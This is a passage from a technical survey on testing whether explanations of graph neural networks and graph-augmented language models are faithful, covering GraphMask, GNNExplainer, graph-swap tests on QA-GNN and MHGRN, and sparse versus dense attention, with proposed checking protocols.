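Dropping the bottom layer did the most damage, which agrees with GraphMask and contradicts GNNExplainer and integrated gradients. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's results and found that it often kept only top-layer edges leading into the predicted answer, another case of hindsight bias. Integrated gradients underestimated the bottom layer's importance because it turns edges on gradually, and meanwhile information from that layer has to pass through partly turned-on edges above.

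The accuracies also show why plain deletion can mislead. When GraphMask dropped every edge in all three layers, the model still scored 45.2 per cent, 12 points more than the 33.1 it scored when only the bottom layer's edges were dropped. Losing more information shouldn't help, so the three-layer test most likely used the learned stand-ins and the bottom-layer test did not. If so, much of the fall to 33.1 came from disrupting the model, and only the ranking of the three layers is useful evidence.

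The edges that GraphMask kept show how the model used its graph. Complement edges, which join mentions with no other relation, made up 73.5 per cent of the graph. GraphMask kept many of them in the bottom layer but none above it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the model uses them to pool context at the start. An earlier test by De Cao and colleagues had suggested that coreference edges, which join different expressions for the same thing, added little. GraphMask kept some of these, almost all in places where matching names would have missed the connection.

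A path of kept edges joined the question's subject to the predicted answer in 72.1 per cent of cases, but it also joined the subject to the average candidate in 69.2 per cent. In the park question, a path from Thorildsplan to Sweden would therefore be little evidence by itself of a chain of reasoning, since there would probably be one to Denmark as well. The model seems to have used its edges to gather evidence about all the candidates before comparing them.

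### Gates that scale messages without filtering them

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also studied a model by Marcheggiani and Titov for semantic role labelling, the task of finding who did what to whom in a sentence. The model passes messages along the links of a grammatical parse. In the full model, which also has a network that reads the sentence in order, GraphMask kept 4 per cent of the messages, and F1 fell from 87.1 to 86.6. In a version with only the graph network, it kept 16 per cent, and F1 fell from 83.8 to 83.1. Most of the kept edges in the full model led directly to words that the model labelled.

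This model already multiplies every message by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The gates averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.07. To test whether the gate values could serve as an explanation, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the average. This removed 42 per cent of the messages and lowered the F1 score by 16.1 per cent, a far larger drop than when GraphMask removed 96 per cent.

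Gate values are a poor guide to which messages the model needs, because a gate can adjust a message's size without deciding whether it gets through. As with attention weights, a large message with a low value can still deliver a lot. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since GraphMask used learned stand-ins for the messages it removed and the gate test apparently did not. Even so, low gate values clearly didn't identify messages the model could do without.

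### GNNExplainer and edge gradients

*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced what is still one of the most widely used methods. For each prediction, it learns a separate mask with a value $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for every edge. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, from August 2025, writes the usual objective as

$$\min_{\Omega}\; \text{CE}(\Omega) + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega).$$

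The first term penalises masks that make the original answer less likely, the second penalises large masks, and the third pushes values towards 0 or 1. A single mask covers the whole model, so it can't show in which layer an edge mattered. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) also objected, in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, that the first term rewards making the answer more likely than it originally was. A mask that turns a low-confidence "Sweden" into a high-confidence one scores well but misrepresents the model.

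The 2025 analysis found that GNNExplainer often just keeps the edges with positive gradients and ignores how large the gradients are, which is much simpler than its objective suggests. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the edge's weight changes. If the gradient is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, strengthening the edge always favours the answer, so training pushes its mask value up to 1. If the gradient is always negative, training pushes the value down to 0.

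A test on nodes with red and blue neighbours supported this. The average cosine similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and a simple list of positive-gradient edges was 0.998, and it was 0.85 on a version of the harder Infection task. The proofs mostly cover linear models with two possible answers, and they consider edges one at a time. The approximation is less reliable in tasks that classify whole graphs, because nearly all the gradients there changed sign between 0 and 1.

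GNNExplainer therefore gives the same low score to an irrelevant edge and to one that counts against the answer. In the colour-counting graph, a blue edge is evidence against "more black", so it would score no higher than a green one. Running the method again with the opposite answer as the target can recover this negative evidence.

On the star graphs, GNNExplainer usually kept about one in six of the edges the model needed. The gradient account alone can't explain this, because it predicts that GNNExplainer would keep all the black edges. The size penalty probably explains the difference, because once one black edge is enough to produce the answer, keeping more of them increases the penalty.

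Gradients are still useful for choosing which edges to test because they take little compute. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight edge-scoring methods on node and edge tasks, using two-layer networks. They removed edges in order of score and counted how often the output fell faster than with a random order, so chance would give 0.5. For node classification, integrated gradients scored 0.87, GNNExplainer 0.54 and GraphMask 0.43. Based on these results, they advise against using GraphMask at all.

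That advice seems too strong for GraphMask as its developers intended it. Nerini and colleagues' GraphMask took between 3 and 12 seconds per explanation and gave different results when repeated, which suggests that they retrained it for each prediction. That version also did badly on the star graphs. They also removed edges outright, whereas GraphMask learns what it can replace with a stand-in. They acknowledge that counting ties as failures can push scores below 0.5. The benchmark does support trying gradients before a slower method trained on one example.

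### Explanations that pass without explaining

Some models select part of the graph and make their prediction from that part alone. Serra and Niepert (2022), in *L2xGNN*, argue that this makes explanations faithful by design, because only the selected edges carry messages. But the selection step takes the whole graph as input, so it can compute the answer and encode it in the choice of edges.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that this can happen in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. In one experiment, they added one comma and one full stop to each sentence in a dataset labelled by sentiment. They then trained three models of this general kind (though not L2xGNN) to present only punctuation as the explanation. Neither mark indicates sentiment, but the models were still about 82 to 83 per cent accurate, within about two points of normally trained ones, because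 the second part of each model could infer the answer from which mark was chosen.

The usual tests often failed to reject these empty explanations. On the sentiment data, the removal test rejected 9 to 44 per cent of them, depending on the model, and the retention test rejected 8 to 51 per cent. The researchers' own test, EST, allows many kinds of changes to the rest of the graph instead of just deleting it. It rejected 49 to 62 per cent on this dataset and at least 94 per cent on two others.

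The Graph Machine also chooses its own pointers, so that choice could carry information in the same way, though nobody has tested this. One check is to change the text outside the traced edges and rerun the whole model, including the selection of edges. If the answer changes, the trace has left something out. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes another check for models that select their own explanations, which is to rerun the model on only the selected edges and see whether it selects them again. On datasets with human-marked explanations, the edges whose selection changed were mostly unimportant, so an edge that drops out on the second run may be unimportant too.

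### A test protocol

Different tests can rank the same explanations differently, so it is important to choose the test before seeing any results. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) both show such differences in ranking.

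1. Write down which edges the trace claims were important, in which layers, and whether each link counts as one edge or two. Choose an output to measure. The gap between the scores for "Sweden" and the next-best candidate is better than a yes or no, because it also shows partial effects.
2. Run the unchanged model and check that it reproduces the logged answer.
3. Replace the messages on the traced edges with a learned stand-in or, if there isn't one, the layer's average message. Record the change in the output, then repeat with the messages set to zero and with the edges deleted.
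4. Restore the traced edges and replace all the others in the same way.
5. Replace the messages on every edge. If the answer survives this, surviving step 4 means very little.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 30 to 100 random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers and from edges that can reach the answer.
7. Repeat everything on other inputs before making a claim about the model in general. Nerini and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 for a first assessment.

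In the table, "changes" and "survives" mean clearly more often, or by a larger margin, than with random edges.

| Traced edges removed | Only traced edges kept | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer survives | Good evidence that these edges mattered for this input, though the list may be incomplete or include edges that weren't needed |
| Answer changes | Answer is lost | The model needed these edges but also needed others, or the reduced graph was too unfamiliar |
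| Answer stays the same | Answer survives | The edges are enough, but the model has another route, or the trace suffers from hindsight bias |
| Answer stays the same | Answer is lost | The trace has probably missed the edges that mattered |
| Same effect as random edges | Same effect as random edges | The test gives no support for the trace |
| Result depends on how the edges were removed | Result depends on how the edges were removed | Some of the effect comes from the method of removal, so report every version |

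## Checking whether the answer came through the graph at all

Many graph-based models can reach an answer without using the graph, because a text encoder reads the question and sends its output directly to the final scoring step. Such a model can display a clear path through its graph even when the text encoder determined the answer. It makes sense to rule this out before testing individual edges.

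Suppose a model answers the park question by adding a score from its text encoder to a score from its graph. The text encoder gives Sweden 4.0 and Denmark 1.5, and the graph gives them 0.4 and 0.3. Sweden wins by 2.6, of which the graph contributed 0.1. The attention weights in the graph still sum to one, so some path has the highest weights, and it could easily be the one from Thorildsplan through Stockholm to Sweden. A reader can't tell from the weights that the graph supplied only 4 per cent of the margin.

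### How QA-GNN and MHGRN turn attention into a path

QA-GNN (2021) and MHGRN (2020) answer multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday concepts. They build a small graph for each answer option, containing the concepts in the question, the concepts in the option, and others on short paths between them. Each model scores every option and picks the one with the highest score. The text encoder is usually RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019.

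QA-GNN computes the score of option $a$ as

$$\text{score}(a) = \text{MLP}(z^{\text{text}}, z^{\text{graph}}, g),$$

where MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, $z^{\text{text}}$ is the text encoder's vector for the question and option together, $z^{\text{graph}}$ is the question node's vector after the last layer, and $g$ is a summary of the other nodes. The question node starts out as $z^{\text{text}}$, so the text encoder influences the score both directly and through the graph.

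Yasunaga and colleagues took their explanations from the highest attention weights, as in the "elevator" example. They also checked whether the weights respond to meaning. One question asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. In the last layer, the weight from the question node was high for "round brush" and low for "hair", and the model correctly chose "art supply". When they removed "not", the weight for "hair" rose and the answer correctly changed to "hair brush". This comparison is better evidence than a single picture, but the text encoder also processes "not", and the question node contains the encoder's vector, so the weights may have followed a decision already made in the text encoder.

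MHGRN, which Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, introduced, sends messages along whole paths within a single layer. The attention weight of a path from node $j$ to node $i$ is

$$\alpha(j, r_1, \dots, r_k, i) = p\big(\text{type}(j), r_1, \dots, r_k, \text{type}(i) \mid s\big),$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the relations along the path, $s$ is the text encoder's vector, and a node's type records whether it comes from the question, the option or neither. To explain an answer, Feng and colleagues take the answer concept and the path length with the highest weights, then show the highest-weighted path of that length ending at that concept. For a question about where a child would sit at a desk, a path of this kind runs from "child" by "at location" to "classroom", and then by "synonym" to the answer, "schoolroom".

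The formula uses relations and node types but not concepts. If "desk" also had an "at location" edge to "classroom", the path from "desk" to "schoolroom" would get the same weight as the one from "child". The concepts determine which paths exist, but not their relative weights. A reader who finds a path convincing because of its words is therefore relying on words that don't affect its weight.

MHGRN also feeds the text encoder's vector directly into its final step. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, RoBERTa-Large scored 68.7 per cent without a graph, compared with 71.1 for MHGRN and 73.4 for QA-GNN, so a graph isn't needed to explain most of the correct answers.

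### Giving each question the wrong graph

Aglionby and Teufel tested both models in 2022 by shuffling the graphs so that each question came with graphs extracted for another question. They reasoned that accuracy should fall to chance or below if the models relied mostly on the graph encoder, but drop little if they relied mostly on the text encoder.

They also tried removing the text encoder's vector from the final scoring step, which cuts the direct route around the graph, and then freezing the text encoder as well, so that it can't learn the task. Without training on the task, RoBERTa-Large's vectors gave accuracy only just above chance. The table shows average accuracy over ten random seeds on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

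| | CommonsenseQA, right graphs | CommonsenseQA, wrong graphs | OpenBookQA, right graphs | OpenBookQA, wrong graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original QA-GNN | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| Direct text route cut | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| Text encoder also frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
| Original MHGRN | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| Direct text route cut | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
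| Text encoder also frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

The original models did about as well with the wrong graphs as with the right ones, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. QA-GNN scored 2.3 points higher on OpenBookQA with the wrong graphs. Its scores there had a standard deviation of about 3 points across seeds, so this difference may well be noise, but it makes a large benefit from the right graphs unlikely.

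The 60.68 is probably the most revealing number for anyone reading traces. This version of QA-GNN had wrong graphs and no direct text route, so almost all its information about the answer must have come from the text encoder through the question node. The messages did travel along the edges, and a removal test might well have shown that those edges were necessary, but the facts they represented had nothing to do with the question.

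MHGRN behaves differently from QA-GNN because the text encoder affects its graph only through the path weights. Cutting the direct route was enough to lower MHGRN's score with wrong graphs on CommonsenseQA to 19.64, while QA-GNN also needed its text encoder frozen. Freezing MHGRN's text encoder as well made no significant difference.

Chance accuracy on CommonsenseQA is 20 per cent, because each question has five options. Aglionby and Teufel give 25 per cent, which is right only for OpenBookQA, where each question has four. They therefore describe MHGRN's accuracy of 24.66 per cent with the right graphs as near chance and conclude that the CommonsenseQA graphs probably contain little useful information. But 24.66 per cent is above the correct chance level, so MHGRN was getting a small but real benefit from the graphs.

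With both changes, QA-GNN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 70.26% to 30.46%, though the 11-point gap in accuracy between right and wrong graphs shows that it now depended on having the right one. Few people would accept so large a loss for more faithful explanations. Aglionby and Teufel acknowledge the loss and leave open how to avoid it, but they argue that faithful explanations are valuable enough to justify further work on designs that keep the two encoders apart, as MHGRN's largely does.

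Aglionby and Teufel call the shuffling test a proxy for faithfulness and warn that, for some of the modified models, it could lead to conclusions that are too strong or too weak. The test measures how much a model depends on having the right graph. A graph explanation can't be faithful without that dependence, but the test doesn't evaluate the explanation itself. QA-GNN with both changes could depend on its graph for all of its accuracy above chance while its attention weights still highlighted the wrong edges. Aglionby and Teufel recommend choosing the edges with a method designed for faithfulness, such as GraphMask, rather than with attention.

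### Retraining and freezing answer different questions

Aglionby and Teufel retrained the model for each experiment, and they list separate training times for right and wrong graphs. The models in the "wrong graphs" columns therefore seem to have been trained on wrong graphs as well as tested on them. The results show that QA-GNN and MHGRN can reach this accuracy without useful graphs. A model trained with the right graphs might still rely on them. Testing this requires freezing the trained model and then changing the graph.

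Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) had already run a test of this kind in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained MHGRN and a simpler model with BERT-Base, a smaller text encoder, then froze both models and altered every edge of the knowledge graph. The table gives MHGRN's accuracy.

| What the trained model received | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
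|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.42 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced with unlikely ones | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| Edges moved to other concepts | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by a trained search | 55.52 | 67.70 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.99 | 66.40 |
| Separate text-only model | 53.41 | 62.00 |

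On OpenBookQA, changing the graph made little difference. MHGRN scored 67.6 per cent with only ten edges left in the entire knowledge graph, and 66.4 per cent when the researchers replaced the graph's vector with zeros. The text-only model scored 62.0 per cent, so a simple comparison with and without the graph would have suggested that the graph added six points. More than four of those points remained when the graph contributed nothing. They may come from training the text encoder alongside another module, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

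On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all the simple alterations eliminated the graph's benefit, so this trained model did use the graph. The abstract's claim that altered graphs "maintain the downstream performance" fits OpenBookQA well, but on CommonsenseQA it is at best half true, and only for graphs altered by the trained search.

The search learned to choose replacement relations that kept accuracy high while making the facts less plausible. In one example, it changed "print is the antonym of handwritten" to "print does not desire handwritten". The altered graph kept slightly more than half of the original graph's benefit on CommonsenseQA. Because the search's reward depended on the true answers, it may have learned to put useful cues into nonsensical facts. If so, the model was still using the graph, but nobody could have guessed how by reading it.

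Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's highest-weighted paths for questions that it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from the original graph scored 0.08 for relevance on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly, and the sample was small and included paths for the wrong options, which are less likely to be relevant. Even so, the neat example paths in papers about these models are probably not typical.

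### When the graph helps but the path doesn't

A model can pass the swap test and still have a misleading path. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced the graph part of QA-GNN with one in which each node and edge holds a single number and the layers only add these numbers up. This graph part has about 3,000 learned parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN, and starts with no information about what the concepts mean. The model with this simpler graph part outscored QA-GNN, by 74.5 per cent to 73.4 on CommonsenseQA and by 70.3 to 67.8 on OpenBookQA.

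An even simpler version counted the edges of each kind in an option's graph and fed the counts to a small neural network. It scored 74.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Its questions come from ConceptNet, so edge counts may partly reflect how people constructed the questions and options.

In the park question, a model of this kind might prefer Sweden because Sweden's graph has more "part of" edges than Denmark's. Swapping in another question's graph would change the answer, correctly showing that the graph mattered. But the path through Stockholm would contain two or three of the edges the model counted, and a reader would mistake that path for a chain of reasoning the model had followed.

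Wang and colleagues found that they could prune QA-GNN heavily without losing accuracy. Pruning left fewer weights in the layers that compute queries and keys, which produce the attention weights used for QA-GNN's explanations, than in the layer that computes values. This is a hint that the model didn't need finely tuned attention to answer as well as it did. They didn't show that QA-GNN itself counts edges.

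### Graph tokens that get attention

The same question arises for newer systems, which often give a large language model the graph as special tokens in its prompt. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues evaluated six of these models on tasks such as sorting research papers, linked by citations, by subject. They attacked the graph's structure by adding or removing links, making at most as many changes at each node as it had links.

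Under attack, an ordinary graph network's accuracy fell from 63.3 to 16.7 per cent. LLaGA, which receives only graph tokens and no text about the paper, fell from 89.8 to 54.4. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM also receive the paper's text. GraphGPT rose slightly, from 49.7 to 50.7, and TEA-GLM stayed at 45.8. An attack that works on one model can be less damaging to another, so these results don't prove that GraphGPT and TEA-GLM ignored the graph. The simplest explanation, which Zhang and colleagues favour, is that they mostly relied on the text.

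Yet GraphGPT gave the graph tokens a substantial share of its attention in the early, middle and late layers. A trace built from those weights would suggest that the graph was important throughout, for a model whose accuracy didn't fall when its graph was badly damaged. (Some of that attention may go to tokens that act as attention sinks.)

LLaGA's graph tokens contained information about the graph. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict links from these tokens, and it did almost as well as one trained on the vectors the tokens came from. A token can therefore contain information about the graph and receive attention without the language model making good use of that information.

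LLaGA clearly used its graph tokens, but only in a narrow way. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the least likely category instead of the most likely, it repeated its original correct answer about 97 per cent of the time. When they replaced the question with a sentence about ducks planning a concert in the park, it still produced a category name about 97 per cent of the time. It seems to have memorised a mapping from graph tokens to labels. Extra training with reworded instructions and new category names improved its results on those two changes, but not on the other two.

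LLaGA would pass a swap test because the graph is its only source of information about the paper. Anyone who wants to call a trace reasoning should therefore also change the question while keeping the graph fixed. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the graph may have determined the answer, but the model wasn't using the graph to answer the question.

Part of the difficulty is that many graph benchmarks barely need the graph's structure, according to several studies cited in *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026). *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) therefore compares graph-language models with baselines that see only the graph or only the text. *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) compares scores with a readable graph, a shuffled graph and no graph, and subtracts the no-graph score from the shuffled-graph score. A similar subtraction on Raman and colleagues' OpenBookQA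 results gives a 5-point gain for the graph with moved edges, which is nearly all of the graph's apparent 6-point benefit.

Language models can benefit from a graph when they read it as plain text. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) found that supplying facts from a knowledge graph helped on questions needing one, two or three steps, when the prompts with and without the facts had the same strict instruction to rely on them. The benefit depended on whether the retrieved part of the graph contained the answer. On questions that required reasoning, the order of the facts, their format and the size of the graph had no measurable effect. A swap test on such a system will usually show a large drop because the swap removes the answer. To test whether the model followed the path, one would have to leave the answer in the graph and break the links that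 lead to it.

### An exact account of the encoder

*Ex-GraphRAG*, also from May 2026, takes a different approach. Its graph encoder, whose output is a sum over nodes, takes the place of the standard one in G-Retriever. If each node has a single vector $x_j$, node $j$ contributes

$$f(x_j) \sum_i \frac{1}{\#\text{dist}(j,i)}\; \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1 + \text{dist}(j,i)}\right).$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network whose only input is node $j$, $\text{dist}(j,i)$ is the number of steps between nodes $j$ and $i$, and $\#\text{dist}(j,i)$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$. The learned function $\rho$ controls how quickly influence fades with distance.

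Suppose that, in the row of four nodes from Thorildsplan to Sweden, $f$ gives 0.6 for each end and 0.1 for each Stockholm node, and $\rho$ leaves its input unchanged. The sum over distances is about 1.83 for the end nodes and 2.08 for the Stockholm nodes. The contributions are then 1.10, 0.21, 0.21 and 1.10, so the two Stockholm nodes supply 16 per cent of the total. But if we remove them, Thorildsplan and Sweden are no longer connected, each contributes only 0.6, and the total falls by 54 per cent. Although the contributions are exact for the original graph, they don't predict the effect of removing a node, because that changes the distances too.

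The new encoder was nearly as accurate as three standard encoders when the retrieved graphs covered one step from the starting nodes, but less accurate than one of them, GIN, when the graphs covered up to three steps. The test used questions about a biomedical knowledge graph, with Llama 3.1 8B as the language model. With one-step graphs, the system's first answer was correct for 28.5 per cent of questions, against 29.1 to 29.7 per cent with the standard encoders. With graphs of up to three steps, it was correct for 29.3 per cent, against 34.1 per cent with GIN and 28.2 and 29.1 per cent with the other two. The paper gives no error bars, so only the three-step gap to GIN looks large enough to take seriously.

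The paper examines in detail one question about medicines that act on the protein MAPK1. Three proteins supplied about 60 per cent of the total contribution from a graph of 200 nodes. The highest-scoring nodes were mostly not linked directly to one another. Drug classes, biological pathways and protein families connected them, but had scores close to zero.

Keeping only the 25 highest-scoring nodes in the context lowered accuracy from 28.5 to 25.7 per cent with the smaller graphs, and from 29.3 to 21.2 per cent with the larger ones, a relative drop of 28 per cent. The paper attributes this to the loss of connecting nodes. That is plausible, and if true, a list of top-scoring nodes can leave out the steps that join them, like Stockholm in the park question. But cutting the context to 25 nodes also removes most of the text the language model reads, and perhaps some correct answers. A fairer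 comparison would remove the same number of low-scoring nodes that don't connect anything.

The scores are guaranteed to be exact only up to the encoder's output. A learned perceptron then converts that output into the graph token, and because this step isn't a sum, the token doesn't divide exactly among the nodes. The scores also don't cover the text copy of the graph, which the language model reads along with the token.

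This limitation could be serious. In Di Francesco and colleagues' tests, G-Retriever did almost as well with a graph token from another example. If the same holds with the new encoder, the scores exactly describe an input that the language model hardly uses. The paper reports no test that swaps the graph token but keeps the text, though one would be quick to run on the trained system.

### The order of checks

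Researchers should swap or blank the graph before interpreting its edges. This takes less work than testing edges one by one, and if the answer doesn't depend on the graph, there is no point in examining the edges.

1. List every route to the answer that avoids the graph, such as a text encoder's vector, a text copy of the graph or, in the Graph Machine, the dense layers.
2. Freeze the trained model and give the question graphs from 20 or more other questions, chosen to be of similar size. If each answer option has its own graph, assign the borrowed graphs to options at random, so that their edge counts can't give the answer away.
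3. Blank the graph as well, by replacing its vector or tokens with an average over many examples. A wrong graph can actively mislead a model, so a drop after swapping but not after blanking doesn't show that the right graph helped.
4. Record the gap between the top answer and its nearest rival on each question. Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, and a model may use its graph on only a small share of questions.
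5. If the answer does depend on the graph, keep the number and kinds of edges the same but break the path that the trace displays. This helps to separate following a path from counting edges or spotting the answer's name.
6. Read the edges, and test them by removal and retention, only for questions that passed the earlier checks.

Retraining on wrong graphs is also useful for choosing between designs, because it shows whether the task needs the graph at all. The frozen test is the relevant one for tracing a single answer from an existing model. In the example at the start, Sweden led Denmark by 2.6 with the right graph. If it still leads by about 2.5 with 20 wrong graphs, the path through Stockholm explains almost nothing about the answer, however high its weights are.

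## Comparing graph edges with dense attention matrices

In a text of 4,096 tokens, one head of an ordinary Transformer computes 8,390,656 attention weights in each layer. A Graph Machine head that retrieves two positions per token uses at most 8,192 edges, about a thousandth as many. The simplest argument for tracing a graph instead of reading a dense matrix is that a person could at least search the shorter list.

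The argument is weaker for the model as a whole, because seven of the Graph Machine's 28 layers are dense. If we count one head per layer, the model has about 59 million links, a quarter of the 235 million in a fully dense model. The seven dense layers contain 99.7 per cent of the Graph Machine's links.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) count the edges through which information can reach the next prediction in an ordinary model with 32 layers and 32 heads. For an input of 100 tokens, there are 5,022,103. The total includes residual connections and multi-layer perceptrons, but more than 99 per cent of the edges are attention edges. With 4,096 tokens, the same model would have more than 8 billion edges.

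Most of these edges matter little to any one prediction. Kervadec and colleagues scored each edge by the size of its message, as a share of everything arriving at the same node. Starting from the last token, they repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge within reach, then ran the model on the chosen edges alone. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. About 0.1 per cent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1 per cent recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability the model had spread over its vocabulary.

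In the 100-token example, 0.1 per cent is still about 5,000 edges. Many of these edges would probably use the same heads whatever the text, because the components chosen for two random passages overlapped by about half. Uncertain predictions also tended to need more edges, though the correlation was weak (0.22 on average). A trace with a fixed number of edges may therefore cover less of the computation for uncertain predictions, which users have the most reason to check.

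### Fewer edges, exact zeros and known meanings

People tend to conflate three advantages of graph edges over dense attention matrices, though a model can have any one without the others. First, a graph can have fewer edges than a dense attention matrix. Second, a missing edge rules out a direct message, whereas softmax attention gives every permitted position some weight, however small. Third, in some graphs each edge has a meaning that somebody defined beforehand, such as "capital of".

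Exact zeros matter because many small weights can add up to a large share of the total. Suppose a dense head gives three tokens a weight of 0.1 each and spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over 1,000 others, so that each of those gets 0.0007. A heat map would show three bright squares, and a cut-off at 0.01 would hide 70 per cent of the weight. If the head had only three edges, the cut-off would hide nothing, because every other token would have a weight of exactly zero.

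A zero rules out only direct transfer in one head of one layer. The information may still arrive through another head or in several steps. For example, the row of four nodes has no edge from Thorildsplan to Sweden, but information about the park reaches Sweden at the third layer.

The known meaning of an edge comes from the people who built the graph. In a knowledge graph, the link between Stockholm and Sweden has a label. A Graph Machine pointer from Sweden to Stockholm has no label, so a reader who takes it to mean "capital of" is guessing. Even a real label describes only the fact in the graph, not how the model uses it. QA-GNN passed messages along labelled edges in the same way when the graph belonged to another question.

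### Whether dense attention follows the links people draw

El and colleagues tested whether a dense model's strongest attention weights form a sensible graph, using four designs that differ only in their attention. Two allow attention only along the links in the data, one with fixed weights and the other with learned weights. The third allows attention between all nodes but adds a bonus to the score for nearby ones, and the fourth allows it between all nodes without a bonus. Every model had one or two layers and, where the weights were learned, one or two heads.

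For the two dense designs, they averaged the heads and multiplied the layers' matrices together, omitting the residual-connection term that attention rollout adds. They then kept only the entries above a threshold, chosen to keep roughly as many entries as there were links in the data. When the two counts are equal, the F1 score is the percentage of real links found among the kept entries.

The table gives the range of F1 scores over the four combinations of layers and heads, and the accuracy of the models with two layers and two heads. The column for random choice follows from the number of nodes and links.

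| Dataset | F1 with bonus (%) | F1 without bonus (%) | F1 for random choice (%) | Accuracy with bonus (%) | Accuracy without bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 37–62 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1 | 86 | 69 |
| Citeseer | 28–42 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1 | 74 | 69 |
| Chameleon | 28–59 | 0.4–1.2 | 0.7 | 63 | 50 |
| Squirrel | 49–86 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.8 | 44 | 36 |
| Cornell | 44–61 | 0.2–1.3 | 0.9 | 62 | 70 |
| Texas | 45–58 | 0.6–3.7 | 1.0 | 75 | 77 |
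| Wisconsin | 41–59 | 1.0–1.5 | 0.8 | 78 | 81 |

Without the bonus, F1 stayed below 4 per cent in every case and was often no better than random choice. The method may slightly disadvantage these models on the larger datasets. El and colleagues searched for the threshold in steps of 0.001, but attention spread evenly over Cora's 2,708 papers gives each a weight of only about 0.0004, so they may have kept far too many or too few entries. However, a measure that needs no threshold also suggests that attention matches the graph's edges poorly. On average, these models gave non-neighbours between 0.55 and 1.28 times as much attention as neighbours.

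The formula for this design also doesn't use the links, so the model could only have guessed them from the words on each page. The low scores show that a dense model can do the task without reconstructing the links, but they don't measure whether it reasoned well.

### Why a match may come from the constraint

High scores are just as hard to interpret. If a one-layer model can attend only along the links in the data, its attention will match those links even when its parameters are random.

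The bonus has a milder version of the same effect. It equals 1 divided by the number of steps between two nodes, so it is 1 for a direct neighbour and 0.5 for a node two steps away. If all the query–key scores were equal, the bonus alone would multiply a neighbour's weight by about 2.7 and the weight of a node two steps away by about 1.6. Each node's neighbours would then get more weight than all other nodes, and a threshold would recover much of the graph even if the model had learned nothing about it. El and colleagues do not report the right baseline, which is an untrained model with the same bonus.

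The formula also doesn't determine the bonus a node gives itself, because its distance from itself is zero. In the models with the bonus, nodes attended mostly to themselves. El and colleagues suggest that these models may classify a page mainly by its own words, but a large built-in bonus for the node itself could produce the same pattern.

The same caution applies to traces of language models. In QA-GNN, a path from "elevator" to "office building" follows links in ConceptNet because the model can pass messages only along those links. The path looks reasonable partly because of the work of the people who compiled ConceptNet.

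In the dense models without a bonus, a few nodes received high attention from nearly all the others. These nodes appear as vertical lines in the matrix when each row represents a node receiving messages. El and colleagues call them reference nodes and suggest that the model classifies a page by comparing it with them. If so, tracing paths along the original links could not reveal this method. But attention sinks would produce the same vertical lines. Measuring the messages from the reference nodes, or blocking those messages, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does neither.

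On the three university datasets (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin), the two dense designs reached similar accuracy with these very different patterns. These datasets have only 183 to 251 pages each, so small differences in accuracy mean little. On Cora and the two sets of Wikipedia articles, Chameleon and Squirrel, the models with the bonus were 8 to 17 points more accurate. The links in these three datasets clearly help with the tasks, but the higher accuracy isn't evidence about any particular trace.

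### Removing edges from a trained Transformer

A dense model can also learn to use few edges without anyone choosing a graph for it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a trained Transformer and give every attention edge a gate:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bern}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j.$$

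The function $\sigma$ turns the query–key product into a probability. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, and a value of 0 removes the message entirely. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the usual softmax weight, so the original model's parameters remain compatible.

Training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's predictions almost as good as before:

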